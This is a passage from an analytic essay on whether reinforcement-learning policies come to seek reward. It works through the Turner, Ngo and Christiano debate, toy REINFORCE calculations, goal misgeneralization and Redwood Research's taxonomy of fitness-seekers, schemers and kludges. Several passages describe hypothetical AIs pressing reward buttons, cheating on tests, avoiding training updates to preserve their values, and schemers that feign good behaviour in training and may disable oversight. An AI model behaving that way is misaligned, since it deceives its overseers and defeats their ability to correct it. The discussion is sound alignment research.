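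Shah's comment is better evidence than Turner's anecdotes because Shah had no essay of his own to defend. He describes people who accept the point and then fail to use it, which is a milder problem than a false belief about definitions.

In the discussion under *Reward is not the optimization target*, one commenter insisted that reward must by definition be what reinforcement learning agents optimize, and that anything else is not such an agent. Most of this claim holds under Ngo's distinction, even though it sounds like the mistake, because the commenter went on to say that agents do this by changing their behaviour over many trials. That describes the whole learning system. Another commenter compared reward to the brain chemicals that make people pursue food and sex, and wrote that an AI will by definition take whatever actions maximize its reward system. This claim does not hold under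 Ngo's distinction, because it is about the actions a finished system chooses.

### Two arguments at cross purposes

Turner's main public evidence that professionals did not understand the point was *Reward is Enough*, a paper by well-known researchers including Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Turner called its thesis "just so wrong". He had spent 15 minutes looking for a reinforcement learning researcher who objected that reward is not the optimization target, found none, and concluded that the field did not understand this.

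Ngo responded by quoting the paper's summary, in which Sutton and his co-authors hypothesize that the objective of maximizing reward is enough to drive behaviour with most, if not all, of the attributes of intelligence. They suggest that agents using powerful reinforcement learning algorithms could develop general intelligence in rich environments with simple rewards. Ngo saw no conflict with Turner's claims, because rewarding a system could be enough to produce intelligent behaviour whether or not the system ends up wanting reward. He asked Turner which part of the summary he disagreed with.

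The wording of the summary supports Ngo, because an agent "with" a learning algorithm is a whole learning system, not a finished policy. But a reader who takes "agent" to mean the trained network could easily read "the objective of maximising reward" as the network's own goal. The hypothesis would still be false if simple rewards are not enough to produce general intelligence, but that would be a different error from the one Turner was looking for.

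Turner reread the paper and found a misunderstanding of his that he had missed on his first rereading. He told Ngo that the paper was much less egregious than he had thought and that he had not been trying hard enough to read other people charitably. He crossed out his original comment and provisionally retracted it. He still believed that Sutton and his co-authors did not understand the key points, and that Ngo underestimated how many people did not. Without the paper, though, his only public evidence was the textbook definition and the survey lines he had quoted in his essay.

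In a later retrospective on the essay, Turner cited a slide from an alignment workshop talk by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, as an example of the claim that reinforcement learning "agents" will maximize reward. Turner had challenged Bengio during questions, and Bengio seemed incredulous. Turner talked to him afterwards and sent him the essay, but Bengio still disagreed. This worried Turner because Bengio has influence on AI policy, and Turner did not want people to dismiss reinforcement learning as a training method because of words like "reward" and "agent".

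A commenter suggested that Turner and Bengio might simply have misunderstood each other. On this reading, Turner meant that a policy need not internalize the reward function, while Bengio meant that training searches for a policy that maximizes the reward function, as far as can be judged from the information available in training. This is the same distinction Ngo drew, and both statements are true.

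Turner didn't accept the diagnosis. He was "pretty sure" Bengio had claimed that trained policies will by default maximize reward, even in situations unlike those in training. He said Bengio's next slide cited *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, by Cohen and co-authors, which Turner described as arguing for a very strong version of the claim. Turner added that Bengio later seemed to clarify or withdraw the claims, but in a way that didn't match the slides, and that this left him confused about Bengio's overall position.

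All of this comes from Turner, so it's hard to say what Bengio believed. If Turner remembers the talk correctly, the commenter's explanation fails, because Bengio's claim was about how policies behave in new situations, not about what the algorithm does. But that claim need not be a mistake about definitions. If Bengio's only reason was that maximizing reward is the point of reinforcement learning, the one-weight robot is a counterexample. If he had an argument that capable networks will generalize toward maximizing reward, he was making a forecast that contradicts Turner's, and the definition reading can't settle which of them is right.

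### Was it trivial, and was anyone wrong?

The definition reading is trivial in the sense that nobody who follows the policy-gradient update can reasonably deny it, but not everyone had noticed it. Turner believed the opposite throughout a doctorate on the subject, and Järviniemi wrote that, although one might think nobody would make such a mistake, "I did." These two admissions are stronger evidence that technically trained people can miss the point than most of what Turner collected about other people. It is much less clear how many reinforcement learning professionals missed it, since "the agent's job is to find a policy" can describe what the training process does. One commenter defended all the lines in Turner's appendix on roughly that basis, arguing that if a training algorithm did not find policies that get a lot of reward, researchers would replace it with one that did.

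The reading is also useful to people who reject Turner's forecasts. Järviniemi, who expects reward-seeking, retracted his review, partly because he had been conforming to people who disagreed with Turner on related topics. He later restored it because he still thought the basic point was true and worth saying.

Turner drew a broader conclusion, that any reasoning based on the premise that AI will optimize reward is "suspect until otherwise supported". Ngo objected that this assumes people had been using the premise in the mistaken way. Whether they had must be checked for each argument separately. An argument fails if its only support is that developers train AI to maximize reward, but at least two arguments do not depend on that. Christiano claims that training will favour policies which choose actions for their expected reward, because they will outperform policies that merely try to do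 the task. Ngo suggests that a strong instrumental interest in reward could become a terminal one. Both could be wrong, but showing this would require facts about how training works.

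## Trained policies are not optimal reward maximizers

On the optimality reading, training in realistic settings produces policies that get less reward than the best possible policy would. *Convergence theorems* seem to contradict this. They show that, under certain conditions, several reinforcement learning methods end with a policy that gets at least as much reward as any other. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that real agents never meet these conditions.

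### What the theorems guarantee

*Value iteration* is one of the simplest methods with such a proof. The program keeps a table with one number for each state, V(s), which is its current estimate of the best return available from there. It goes through the table again and again, replacing every entry as follows:

V(s) ← the largest value, over all actions a, of r(s, a) + γ × V(s′)

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A high value in one state raises the values of neighbouring states, then of their neighbours, and so on.

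Turner's illustration is an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Suppose someone at home can stay there for a reward of 1 a day, or go to the airport for nothing. From the airport the person flies to a foreign city, again for nothing, and there takes the drug, which pays 100 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9 and every entry starting at zero, the table changes like this:

| Pass through the table | Home | Airport | Foreign city |
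|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 81 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 | 81 | 90 | 100 |

For two passes, staying at home looks best. In the third, the value of leaving (0.9 × 90 = 81) overtakes the value of staying (1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71), and the preferred action doesn't change after that. Staying at home forever is worth only 10, so the final policy sends the person to the airport. Turner argues that if people's own learning algorithm were guaranteed to find an optimal policy like this, it could make them addicts.

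The person in this example never tried the drug. Value iteration works because the program knows every reward and the result of every action in advance. Most learning agents have no such knowledge and must find out by acting. The summary table in Yonsei University's *Convergent Properties of Planning and RL Algorithms* lists value iteration as needing a model but no exploration, and *Q-learning* as needing exploration but no model. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action, and corrects it after each step that the agent takes:

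Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (the largest Q(s′, a′) over all next actions a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracketed term is the difference between what the agent found on that step and what it had estimated. Each correction changes only the entry for the action the agent took, so an action it never takes keeps its starting value. One try isn't enough either, because an action's result may be partly random and the estimate for the next state is still changing. *On the convergence of cycle detection for navigational reinforcement learning* (2015) notes that the standard proofs therefore assume that the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. A Q-learner gets the guarantee about the drug only if it takes the drug repeatedly.

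### Why the conditions fail

Turner thought that real agents obviously don't explore like this, since an AI that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself. He argued that a real agent won't explore wireheading just for completeness either, and concluded that the theorems don't apply "even in spirit". In the comments, Byrnes gave the example of an agent that drops an anvil on its head because it hasn't tried that yet.

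This argument is stronger for robots than for software. A game-playing program can lose a million simulated games, and a language model can fail a coding test, without harm. The problem for their designers is instead the number of possible situations. A camera with 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, can produce 2^10,000 images, a number with more than 3,000 digits. No table could hold a row for each image, and no agent will see most of them even once.

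Designers therefore replace the table with a neural network, whose weights serve all states. A correction made for one image also changes the network's output for others, sometimes for the worse, whereas the standard proofs rely on separate table entries. The control theorist Sean Meyn writes that even after four decades of research there is little theory giving conditions under which Q-learning converges in this setting. There is also little theory on whether the equation Q-learning is meant to solve has a solution. Modern networks have billions of dimensions, but *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (Mehta and Meyn, 2026) gives a one-dimensional example in which the equation may have no solution when the agent explores by a fixed rule that ignores what it has learned.

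The guarantees can be limited even for a small table. *Markov decision processes* (2025) proves that a method that learns from the returns of complete episodes reaches the best policy when the discount factor is below one half. With such a factor, a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of an immediate one, whereas practitioners often use factors around 0.99. The paper also gives a counterexample for factors of one half and above, but it is for a broader family of algorithms, so the method itself may still work there.

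The failed conditions remove a reason to expect training to find the optimal policy, but they don't prove that it won't. Networks often train well without a theorem guaranteeing it. Any argument that training misses the optimal policy has to rest on how the updates work and what trained systems do.

### The button that pays 100

Suppose the trash robot makes one choice per episode, either finishing the task for a reward of 1 or pressing the reward button for a reward of 100. A single weight θ sets the probability p of pressing the button, again through the logistic function, and p starts at one in a million. The developers train the robot using REINFORCE with no baseline and a learning rate of 0.01.

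If the robot presses the button, θ rises by 0.01 × 100 × (1 − p), or almost exactly 1. If it finishes the task, θ falls by 0.01 × 1 × p, which is a hundred-millionth. Weighting each change by its probability gives the expected update per episode:

0.01 × (100 − 1) × p × (1 − p) ≈ 0.00000099

The expected update is positive, so on average training pushes the robot toward the button, as one would expect from the algorithm's target. But a training run is updated only on the episodes that happen. The chance that 10,000 episodes include at least one press is 1 − 0.999999^10,000, or about 1%. In the other 99% of runs, θ falls by 0.0001, which makes the robot very slightly less likely to press. With a baseline of 1, θ would not change in those runs.

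Even in the lucky run, one press raises θ by 1, which raises p to only about 2.7 in a million. The robot then needs about 370,000 more episodes, on average, before it presses again.

If the robot starts at p = 1%, with everything else the same, the expected update is 0.0098, about 10,000 times larger. The first press comes after 100 episodes on average and raises p to about 2.6%. The second raises it to nearly 7%. After the sixth, roughly 170 episodes from the start, the robot prefers the button to the task. By the end of the 10,000 episodes, it presses the button well over 99% of the time.

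| | Starts at one in a million | Starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected change in θ per episode | 0.00000099 | 0.0098 |
| Chance of at least one press in 10,000 episodes | About 1% | Practically certain |
| Usual result after 10,000 episodes | Finishes the task | Presses the button |

Both columns have the same rewards, algorithm and best possible policy. Only the starting probability differs, and the reward function doesn't determine it. It depends on what the network could already do before training and on how the developers make it explore. A language model pretrained on thousands of descriptions of people cheating on tests may well have a starting probability closer to the one in the right-hand column.

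More training does not necessarily help. Turner suggested that a network might settle so quickly on strategies that already work that its chance of stumbling on an unusual one keeps shrinking, and that even endless training might then never find it. He said he hadn't checked the mathematics, but it holds if the chance shrinks fast enough. If p starts at one in a million and halves every 10,000 episodes, the expected number of presses is 0.01 in the first 10,000 episodes, 0.005 in the next 10,000, and so on, and the total never exceeds 0.02. The robot would then have at most a 2% chance of ever pressing the button, however long it trained. In the toy calculation, p falls far more slowly, and the robot would eventually find the button.

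The calculation also shows that limits on exploration give no protection when the robot already uses the higher-reward behavior regularly. Suppose it has two ways of binning a can and uses them equally often, but one earns a reward of 1.1 instead of 1 because the human with the button has a better view of it. The expected update toward that way is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00025. This is about 250 times the update toward the one-in-a-million button, and it doesn't depend on a rare discovery. Lukas Finnveden made a similar distinction in the discussion under *Reward is not the optimization target*. He found it plausible that incomplete exploration leaves an agent wanting to do the task if reward and task differ only when the AI seizes control of the reward. He found it less plausible if small differences are always present, as when an AI can nearly always score a little better by working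 out what its human raters will like.

### Agents that fall short in training

In another discussion, someone argued that policies must at least behave as reward maximizers in the situations they trained on. Turner replied that training produces counterexamples "all the time". DQN, an early DeepMind program that learned Atari games by combining Q-learning with a neural network, still died in games it had practised at length. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, became extremely strong, but Turner doubted that it plays perfectly.

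He also imagined a glitch in StarCraft, a strategy game that DeepMind's AlphaStar learned to play at a high level. The glitch gives a million points to a player who performs 300 precise actions in sequence. Even if AlphaStar took each correct action with 90% probability, it would complete the sequence about twice in 100 trillion attempts. The best policy in that environment uses the glitch every time, but AlphaStar would never learn that policy in training.

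Unlike the glitch, which is a thought experiment, DQN and AlphaZero are real systems, and they establish the optimality reading about as firmly as examples can. Turner anticipated the objection that DQN was simply a poor algorithm and replied that it was a substantial advance in its time. He saw no reason to think that developers will build general AI with a method that reaches the maximum reward rather than one that "squeaks by" with a decent score and still produces something very clever.

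This reading must stay limited to realistic settings, though, because a one-weight robot with two actions can get arbitrarily close to optimal, and so can a network that learns noughts and crosses. How far a policy falls short of optimal matters more than whether it does. A policy that gets 99.9% of the possible reward is not optimal, but it is close enough for many purposes, including some dangerous ones.

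### Raspberries and blueberries

So far the agents miss reward because they never come across it. Turner also argued, in his exchange with Christiano, that a capable agent might miss it on purpose. He imagined a smart, reflective agent whose training has given it a reward of 1 for each raspberry. The agent now faces a maze that contains a blueberry worth 100. The argument runs in steps:

- The agent wants raspberries, because past updates strengthened the decisions that led to them.
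- It understands its own training well enough to predict that eating the blueberry would produce a large update toward blueberries.
- After that update it would go after blueberries and collect fewer raspberries.
- It prefers the future with more raspberries, so it stays out of the maze.
- Because it never enters the maze, training has no blueberry episodes to learn from, and the expected update toward blueberries is zero.

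In the button formula, the agent has set its own p to zero. Behaviour that keeps an agent from experiences that would change it can therefore be stable, even if other behaviour would earn much more reward. Byrnes thought that designers would more or less have to build agents capable of avoiding such experiences. An agent with enough foresight to avoid the anvil also has enough to avoid an addictive drug, and one that has come to care about its task may avoid situations where reward and task diverge. He said he was describing algorithms and not proposing a safety measure, since an agent can lock in bad values in the same way.

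Jacob Cannell, another commenter, found the combination of traits in Turner's agent implausible. He argued that an agent needs a model of the future to predict how training will change it, and that such a model would also predict the 100 points. Any sensible agent with that model, he thought, would go and get them. He offered to bet that EfficientZero, a program that plans its moves in Atari games with a learned model, would take the blueberry.

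A different commenter defended Turner, arguing that an agent can use a model to predict results and still choose among them by learned values, just as a chess program follows a line that looks promising without seeing a checkmate. Cannell replied that EfficientZero also has learned values, and that training corrects them. He said every good new plan it discovers is a blueberry, so it would never learn anything if it avoided them.

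Cannell is probably right about EfficientZero, which chooses its moves partly by predicted reward, but the bet would be a poor test of Turner's argument. EfficientZero's model predicts the game but not how training will change EfficientZero, so the program can't act on a forecast of its changed values. Knowing that other agents are model-based also isn't enough to tell what they would do. A comment under *When is reward ever the optimization target* points out that a model-based algorithm may learn something that does not optimize reward, and a model-free one may learn something that does.

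Turner's better reply was that long before anyone knew about the brain's reward circuitry, people noticed that giving in to a vice makes the next lapse more likely, and some avoided the vice for that reason. Foreseeing a change in one's values does not require thinking about reward. Cannell accepted that people avoid drugs in something like this way, but thought they can do so because pleasure is only one part of what they want. Turner said he was showing only that such avoidance can happen, and was not sure when an agent would start doing it.

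A commenter in the discussion then pointed out that the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* implies the opposite prediction. On that paper's account of deception, an agent that likes raspberries and expects a high reward for eating blueberries should eat the blueberries to protect its love of raspberries, because training would change the agent if it scored low and leave it as it is if it scored high. Like the agent that avoids the blueberry, this agent wants to keep its values.

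The commenter suggested that whether the agent should eat the blueberries depends on which thought the update strengthens. If it strengthens "get blueberries", the agent should avoid them, but if it strengthens "get blueberries so that I can go on getting raspberries later", eating them is safe.

Byrnes replied that the two predictions concern different kinds of learning. The 2019 paper mostly deals with model-free training that updates at the end of each episode, which he compared to evolution. An animal whose genes make it want raspberries to be eaten best achieves that goal by leaving as many descendants as possible, since they will carry the same genes and eat raspberries too. Byrnes had in mind a model-based agent that learns continuously, as a person does within one lifetime. A person who wants raspberries should not take a drug that will replace that desire with another. More generally,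 according to a further comment, if training selects among whole policies, each policy should get as much reward as it can, but if training acts on parts of a policy, the policy should earn reward only by doing what it already values, even when that means less reward overall.

Byrnes's answer explains how both predictions could be true, but it is awkward for Turner. REINFORCE is model-free and updates at the end of the episode, and those are the conditions under which the agent eats the blueberry. The comparison with evolution is loose, however. Evolution keeps or discards whole genomes, whereas a policy-gradient update adjusts the weights that contributed to the rewarded actions, so it acts on parts of a policy even when it comes at the end of the episode. Nobody in the discussion had evidence about which thought would gain strength in a real network, which is an empirical question.

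The agent that eats the blueberry collects all the reward it can find, so it comes closer to the maximum reward than Turner's agent does, but its goal is raspberries throughout.

### Why critics can accept this reading

Christiano, Turner's most persistent critic on reward-seeking, accepted the optimality reading in his first comment. He agreed that gradient descent generally won't find optimal policies, and thought the policies it does find probably can't be described purely as optimizing anything. But he couldn't see which particular failures Turner had in mind, or why they would change the outlook for alignment. His own forecast requires only that reward-seeking policies outscore the alternatives, not that they reach the highest possible score.

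In his reply, Turner granted that an agent forced to wirehead would become a wireheader, and said that his claim was therefore mostly about exploration and about agents that influence their own training. Byrnes also thought incomplete exploration was very important. Christiano told Byrnes that incomplete exploration would plausibly lead an agent to learn the task instead of reward only if reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. This confused Ngo, who thought incomplete exploration may leave agents with goals other than reward before training converges. Ngo asked why, if Christiano meant optimal policies, he thought they were the most important case.

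So the optimality reading defeats one argument that a trained AI will seize the reward button, namely that the best possible policy for its reward function would do so and training finds that policy. In realistic settings, training does not find the best possible policy. Forecasts that assume it does need other support, and studies of optimal policies describe trained ones only as far as training gets close to optimal.

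A shortfall in reward is little evidence about a policy's goals, as the example of the clumsy robot that loved button presses showed. A policy can also fall short through ignorance. Suppose two robots have each binned cans for 10,000 episodes without pressing the button. One cares about cans. The other cares only about reward, but it doesn't know the button exists and bins cans because it has found no other source of reward. Their training records are identical, and both fall 99 points short of the maximum in every episode.

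Once someone tells the robots about the button, the one that cares about cans may carry on as before, but the one that cares about reward can press it at the first opportunity. It can do this even if training has never reinforced a press, because its probability of pressing depended on what it knew. The one-in-a-million calculation shows that training is unlikely to teach a robot to press the button, but it doesn't cover a robot that has learned to seek reward in some other way and then works out where the button is.

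## Reward is not usually the policy's terminal goal

The two robots with identical training records, one caring about cans and the other about reward, illustrate the main argument for the terminal-goal reading. A commenter in the discussion under *Reward is not the optimization target* called the problem an *identifiability gap*. Many different ways of thinking lead to the same reward, so the reward a policy collects doesn't identify what the policy wants. The argument has three steps:

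- In training, many motives earn the same reward.
- Updates strengthen whatever leads to reward, whether or not the policy acted for the sake of reward.
- A policy's high reward is therefore no reason to single out reward as its goal.

Turner describes an agent that gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, which is also the only red object. Selecting for reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. He expected many things to correlate with reward in this way. He also considered why an early agent wouldn't think "putting trash away will lead to reward" and have that thought strengthened. He replied by asking why a robot working in a blue room wouldn't think that putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue.

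### Three robots with the same record

Suppose developers train three trash robots. One wants cans in the bin, one wants human approval, and one wants reward. A human watches every episode, is pleased whenever a can lands in the bin, and presses a button that gives the robot reward. All three robots bin every can and get the same return. The training process can't distinguish them, because it receives their actions and rewards but not their motives.

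We can tell the robots apart only by giving them an unusual choice. Each now has time for only one of three things: binning a can that nobody will ever notice, fetching the glasses the human is looking for (she won't press the button for that), or pressing the button while nobody is watching. The first robot bins the can and the third presses the button. The second, which wants approval, fetches the glasses. Without the glasses, we could not identify the second robot, because neither of the other options pleases anyone.

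Now put all three motives into one network. Before each episode, the network picks one motive to control the robot, with starting probabilities of 60% for cans, 30% for approval and 10% for reward. Each motive has an adjustable score, and a higher score makes the network pick it more often. Under the usual rule for turning scores into probabilities, the expected REINFORCE change in a motive's score is

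α × p × (r − r̄)

where p is the probability of picking that motive, r is the reward it earns, and r̄ is the average reward over all three. If every motive earns 1, then r̄ is also 1 and the expected change is zero. With a baseline of 1, no single episode changes the scores either, and training ends where it began, at 60%, 30% and 10%.

This supports the commenter's conclusion that anyone who expects a policy to choose reward without the task needs some reason besides its performance in training. But because the motives are tied, training doesn't favor any of them. Had the network started at 60% for reward and 10% for cans, the same training would have left it mostly wanting reward. The identifiability gap therefore doesn't show that reward is usually not the terminal goal. That conclusion also requires motives other than reward to start with an advantage or gain one during training.

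The tie is also an idealization, which Turner adopted "for simplicity". When reward and task diverge, a motive that tracks reward more closely gets more reward and is strengthened relative to other motives. Christiano's case against the not-learned reading depends on this.

### What could favour one motive over another

Turner gave Christiano a reason to expect an agent to develop motives about the world before motives about reward. Suppose training rewards an agent for finishing a maze in which it had to move right. Over many mazes, the updates must favour moving right when the exit is on the right but not when a wall is there, so the network has to represent exits and walls. It doesn't have to represent the memory location that holds the reward, even though the number stored there correlates perfectly with the updates. Turner therefore expected features of the maze to guide the agent's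 decisions, and saw no equivalent argument for features of the reward mechanism.

This account fits experiments on *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, researchers rewarded a program for reaching a coin, which was at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. Reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, and the program had learned something closer to going right.

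The experiment is good evidence for the first step of the argument, but poor evidence about how often capable networks have reward as a goal. A network trained from scratch on a platform game has no concept of reward that could become its goal, whereas a pretrained language model does. The maze experiment has the same limitation.

One commenter used CoinRun to argue that trained agents pursue something close to reward. The commenter said they maximize a plausible extension of the reward function they trained on, and so collect far more reward in similar new situations than randomly chosen agents would. Turner thought this was probably true but predicted little, and he preferred to ask which stand-in for reward a given training process would produce.

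The blue wall in Turner's reply coincides with reward in one room, while reward is present in every task. If a language model trains equally on 100 kinds of task, a motive specific to one kind can gain strength in only 1% of episodes, while a motive to score well can gain strength in all of them. Turner acknowledged that broad training might strengthen reward-based thinking in this way, with mazes and sonnets both contributing, but added that it selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

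*Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives more weight to how broadly a goal applies. It lists reward-seeking among several simple goals that apply in every context, which training might favour because it reinforces them in more circumstances. A commenter questioned how much simpler such a goal makes the network as a whole. The network still has to learn how to write a sonnet or solve a maze, and "I should do well on evaluations" is a tiny part of that skill. If wanting a high score doesn't make the rest easier to learn, it is no more likely than many other motives.

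The commenter's point is strongest when each task has one fixed standard of success. A language model must satisfy many different graders, so the standard changes from prompt to prompt, and one motive to meet whatever standard applies could replace many narrower ones. Breadth may therefore favour reward-seeking more in today's language models than in Turner's robot.

### The evidence from people and evolution

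People are Turner's main real-world example of capable learners with goals other than reward. On his account, they acquire their values through reinforcement learning in the brain, come to care about things such as dogs, and usually avoid wireheading because it would make them stop caring about those things.

Christiano thought the comparison was weak evidence. Human brains do much more than search for behaviour that gets a high reward, and he thought these other processes have a massive effect on what people want. To him, the details of people's desire for their children's success, and of their fear of death, did not seem to fit the theory that all desires come from reinforcement learning on an internal reward. If genes install some of these desires more directly, a parent's choice to put a child before pleasure is little evidence of what training on reward alone would produce.

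Turner replied that he had not claimed people are purely reinforcement learners, and that complicated behaviour does not require a complicated learning process. For example, GPT-3, an early large language model, is far more complex than the procedure that trained it. His point about complexity is fair, but it doesn't address Christiano's two examples.

Byrnes defended the human comparison by asking what a "pure" reinforcement learner would be. The code for a model-based agent includes a part that learns to predict the world, a part that calculates reward, and various other parts, yet programmers would still call the whole thing a reinforcement learning agent. He thinks the brain works roughly like this, with some inborn machinery such as the circuit that regulates the heartbeat, but he called his view a conjecture that the psychologist Steven Pinker would strongly oppose. He thinks the brain's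 reward function has an outsized influence on people's goals, though other things matter too.

Byrnes's version is easier to defend than Turner's because it covers only human-like model-based learners and uses the softer wording "won't necessarily". Humans are then an example of what can happen, but one species can't show what usually happens, especially in policy-gradient training, which works differently from the learning Byrnes describes.

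Christiano found evolution a much stronger argument for Turner's position than human learning, but he didn't think human desires were as far from genetic fitness as Turner implied. He wrote that people seem to have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and that further selection would make it stronger. Turner could answer that AI training also stops at some point, so what endless selection would produce doesn't matter.

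Another difference between evolution and training is harder for Turner to answer. Until recently nobody had a concept of genes, so evolution could not attach a desire to an existing concept of genetic fitness. A pretrained language model already has the concept of reward, so evolution's failure to make people want genetic fitness is weak evidence that training will fail to make such a model want reward.

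*Two notions of a goal* sets evolution aside for a different reason. People are born with few goals, such as suckling, and learn most of the rest from feedback during their lives. The post agrees with Turner that agents typically don't learn to pursue reward itself, but argues that reward does more than shape habits. Someone who is still learning must weigh a known pleasure, such as a favourite ice cream, against the chance of finding something better. That takes a common scale of value, which the post calls a "success metric" and distinguishes from the states the learner pursues. The argument mainly concerns agents that never stop learning, so it doesn't challenge the claim that reward is not usually a frozen policy's terminal goal.

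### Can a means become an end?

Turner originally wrote that reward does not "magically" create thoughts about reward and then reinforce them. Ngo objected that an intelligent policy will think about reward without any magic. Turner didn't dispute this, but changed "magically" to "automatically" and explained that he had meant the combination of creating the thoughts and reinforcing them. Ngo suggested saying instead that reward doesn't automatically turn reward-focused thoughts into terminal values.

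That wording made their remaining disagreement clear. Ngo argued that if everyone accepts that reward is likely to become a strong instrumental value, then it is also plausible as a terminal value, unless the two kinds of value arise in very different ways. He added that the line between them isn't clear even in people. Someone who starts working only to pay the rent may keep accumulating money long after rent stops being a worry.

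Redwood Research describes a process that could produce this change. A *schemer* is an AI that behaves well in training in order to gain power later for some long-term goal. Its thinking has to include something like "seek reward because it serves my goal, and stop if it no longer does". In training, seeking reward always serves the goal, so the schemer never uses the instruction to stop. If it loses that unused instruction, it will seek reward, or something close to it, for its own sake.

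This supports Ngo's argument, but the policy-gradient update alone wouldn't make the extra reasoning waste away. A calculation that never affects the network's actions has a gradient of about zero, so the update neither strengthens nor weakens it. Something else would have to remove it, such as a penalty on large weights, which many developers use, or later updates that happen to overwrite it. Redwood Research says only that one might expect the extra reasoning to waste away, and doubts that it would necessarily arise in the first place.

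A network also may not have terminal and instrumental goals at all. *Two notions of a goal* restricts the distinction to policies that plan with ends and means. This plausibly includes people and excludes fruit flies, which learn from reward but can't plan. The robot with one weight can't plan either, so there is no point asking whether it wants cans for their own sake. A language model that writes out a plan before acting is a better candidate for having such goals, though its stated plan may not match the calculation that produced its actions.

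Even for a policy that does plan, telling it that reward no longer leads to anything, as with the button robot, can show that reward is an instrumental goal more reliably than it can show that reward is a terminal one. A policy that stops was seeking reward as a means, but one that carries on may value reward for its own sake, be acting from habit, or not believe what it was told.

Some people think the distinction matters less than Turner supposes. In a related discussion, one participant compared a reward-seeking AI to a man trying to get into the White House. We can predict that he will probably be caught and jailed even if we don't know why he wants to get in. Another participant replied that the distinction matters for how agents acquire goals, and gave the example of a monk who works out exactly where reward comes from but doesn't seek it. Both are right about the questions they address.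 The intruder's motive doesn't affect what happens to him, but Turner's forecast is about motives, so an AI that seeks reward only as a means doesn't contradict it.

### Which motives selection allows

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post of December 2025, approaches the problem by asking which motives would cause their own survival. In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, its author explains the method. Training is a chain of causes in which a motive produces an action, the action earns reward, and the reward leads training to strengthen the motive. The strengthened motive then influences what the AI does after its developers deploy it, and this influence may bring the AI long-term power. The motives most likely to survive are those whose actions do most to keep them in the network. The author describes three families:

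- *Fitness-seekers* want influence over the deployed AI's behaviour, or something that closely leads to it, such as reward, for its own sake.
- *Schemers* want the same influence as a means to long-term power, which they could use for almost any goal.
- *Kludges* are bundles of narrower motives that fit the training tasks, such as hardcoding the answers to tests or flattering the user.

If one kind of behaviour is best, an ideal member of each family behaves that way in training. For instance, all three would cheat on a test whenever cheating earned more reward. This is the same identifiability gap as with the three robots, but the motives are more sophisticated. After deployment, a schemer may try to disable human oversight, while a kludge is unlikely to pursue a new strategy competently because its motives fit only the situations it trained on.

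Schemers and kludges both fit the terminal-goal reading, since neither wants reward for its own sake. They are two of the three families, but that doesn't mean two-thirds of AIs would be schemers or kludges, and the author gives no probabilities. The author acknowledges in the follow-up that the model leaves out how an AI's motives change when it reflects on them, which the author thinks might be the main cause of AI motives. The author also expects AIs to influence one another's motives, much as human cultures shape what people want. So the model shows that selection is compatible with Turner's forecast, but it can't show that the forecast is likely to come true.

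Writing for Redwood Research, the same author argues that fitness-seekers are favoured over schemers because they have a single, simple goal that applies everywhere and don't need a schemer's extra reasoning. The author still considers it "far from certain" that fitness-seekers will arise. One reason is inoculation prompting, in which developers train the AI with a prompt that openly permits cheating. An AI that wants to follow instructions can then earn nearly as much reward as one that wants reward.

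The post also divides fitness-seekers by what they want, and finds that those who want reward "aren't particularly privileged". Three of the possible targets are:

- the reward for the current episode;
- the return on a single action;
- influence on the deployed AI's behaviour, by whatever route.

When a language model gets one reward at the end of its answer, the return on each action normally equals the reward for the episode, so training can't distinguish an AI that seeks one from an AI that seeks the other. The return and the episode reward diverge when rewards arrive at several points. An AI that wants influence may even give up reward to keep its position. PPO's limit on each update can favour such an AI, because beyond a certain point a higher return doesn't strengthen an action further. A policy that takes risks for an enormous return then gets no more reinforcement than one that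 takes a safer, large return.

*Reward* can mean more than one thing. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* distinguishes an AI that maximizes reward only in the current training episode from one that wants reward for a larger "self", such as every model with the same weights. Redwood Research counts an AI as reward-seeking if it wants either the number that the training process uses or something just upstream of it, such as the score that a reward model would assign.

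The more finely we divide these targets, the more easily the terminal-goal reading comes true. Suppose, purely for illustration, that training produced 100 AIs, of which 40 were kludges, 20 were schemers and 40 were fitness-seekers, with the fitness-seekers split evenly among four targets. Only 10 would have the reward signal itself as their terminal goal, so Turner's forecast would be right. But another 30 would want something that usually brings reward, and for many practical purposes they would resemble the AI he thought people should stop expecting.

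Redwood Research also discusses a version of the three robots' unusual choice for real systems, which it calls an *honest test*. Developers truthfully offer an AI full control over its weights and training inside a sealed environment, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that cares only about reward in the current episode should accept, even if the developers then won't deploy it. An AI that wants influence should refuse to avoid giving itself away. But an AI that wants reward may also refuse if it suspects the developers will interrupt it and train the behaviour away. Acceptance would therefore be stronger evidence of the AI's motive than refusal, which fits almost any motive.

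Real AIs are unlikely to fit neatly into one family, and Redwood Research expects their motives to be mixed. The word "primarily" in Turner's forecast is therefore a matter of degree, and an AI's primary motive may change over time. Suppose an AI leaves training with a strong desire for reward in the current episode and a slight interest in some long-term goal. At that point it is a counterexample to the terminal-goal reading. If it later reflects on its goals, Redwood Research thinks the long-term goal is somewhat likely to prevail, because a desire for reward now gives the AI little reason to preserve that desire for the future. The AI would then stop being a counterexample without any further training.

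## Reward-seeking is unlikely to be learned at all

An AI that seeks reward only as a means to something else fits the terminal-goal reading but counts against the not-learned reading. Turner never fully held the not-learned reading, but it is the one that Christiano and others attacked, and the main arguments for it come from *Reward is not the optimization target*:

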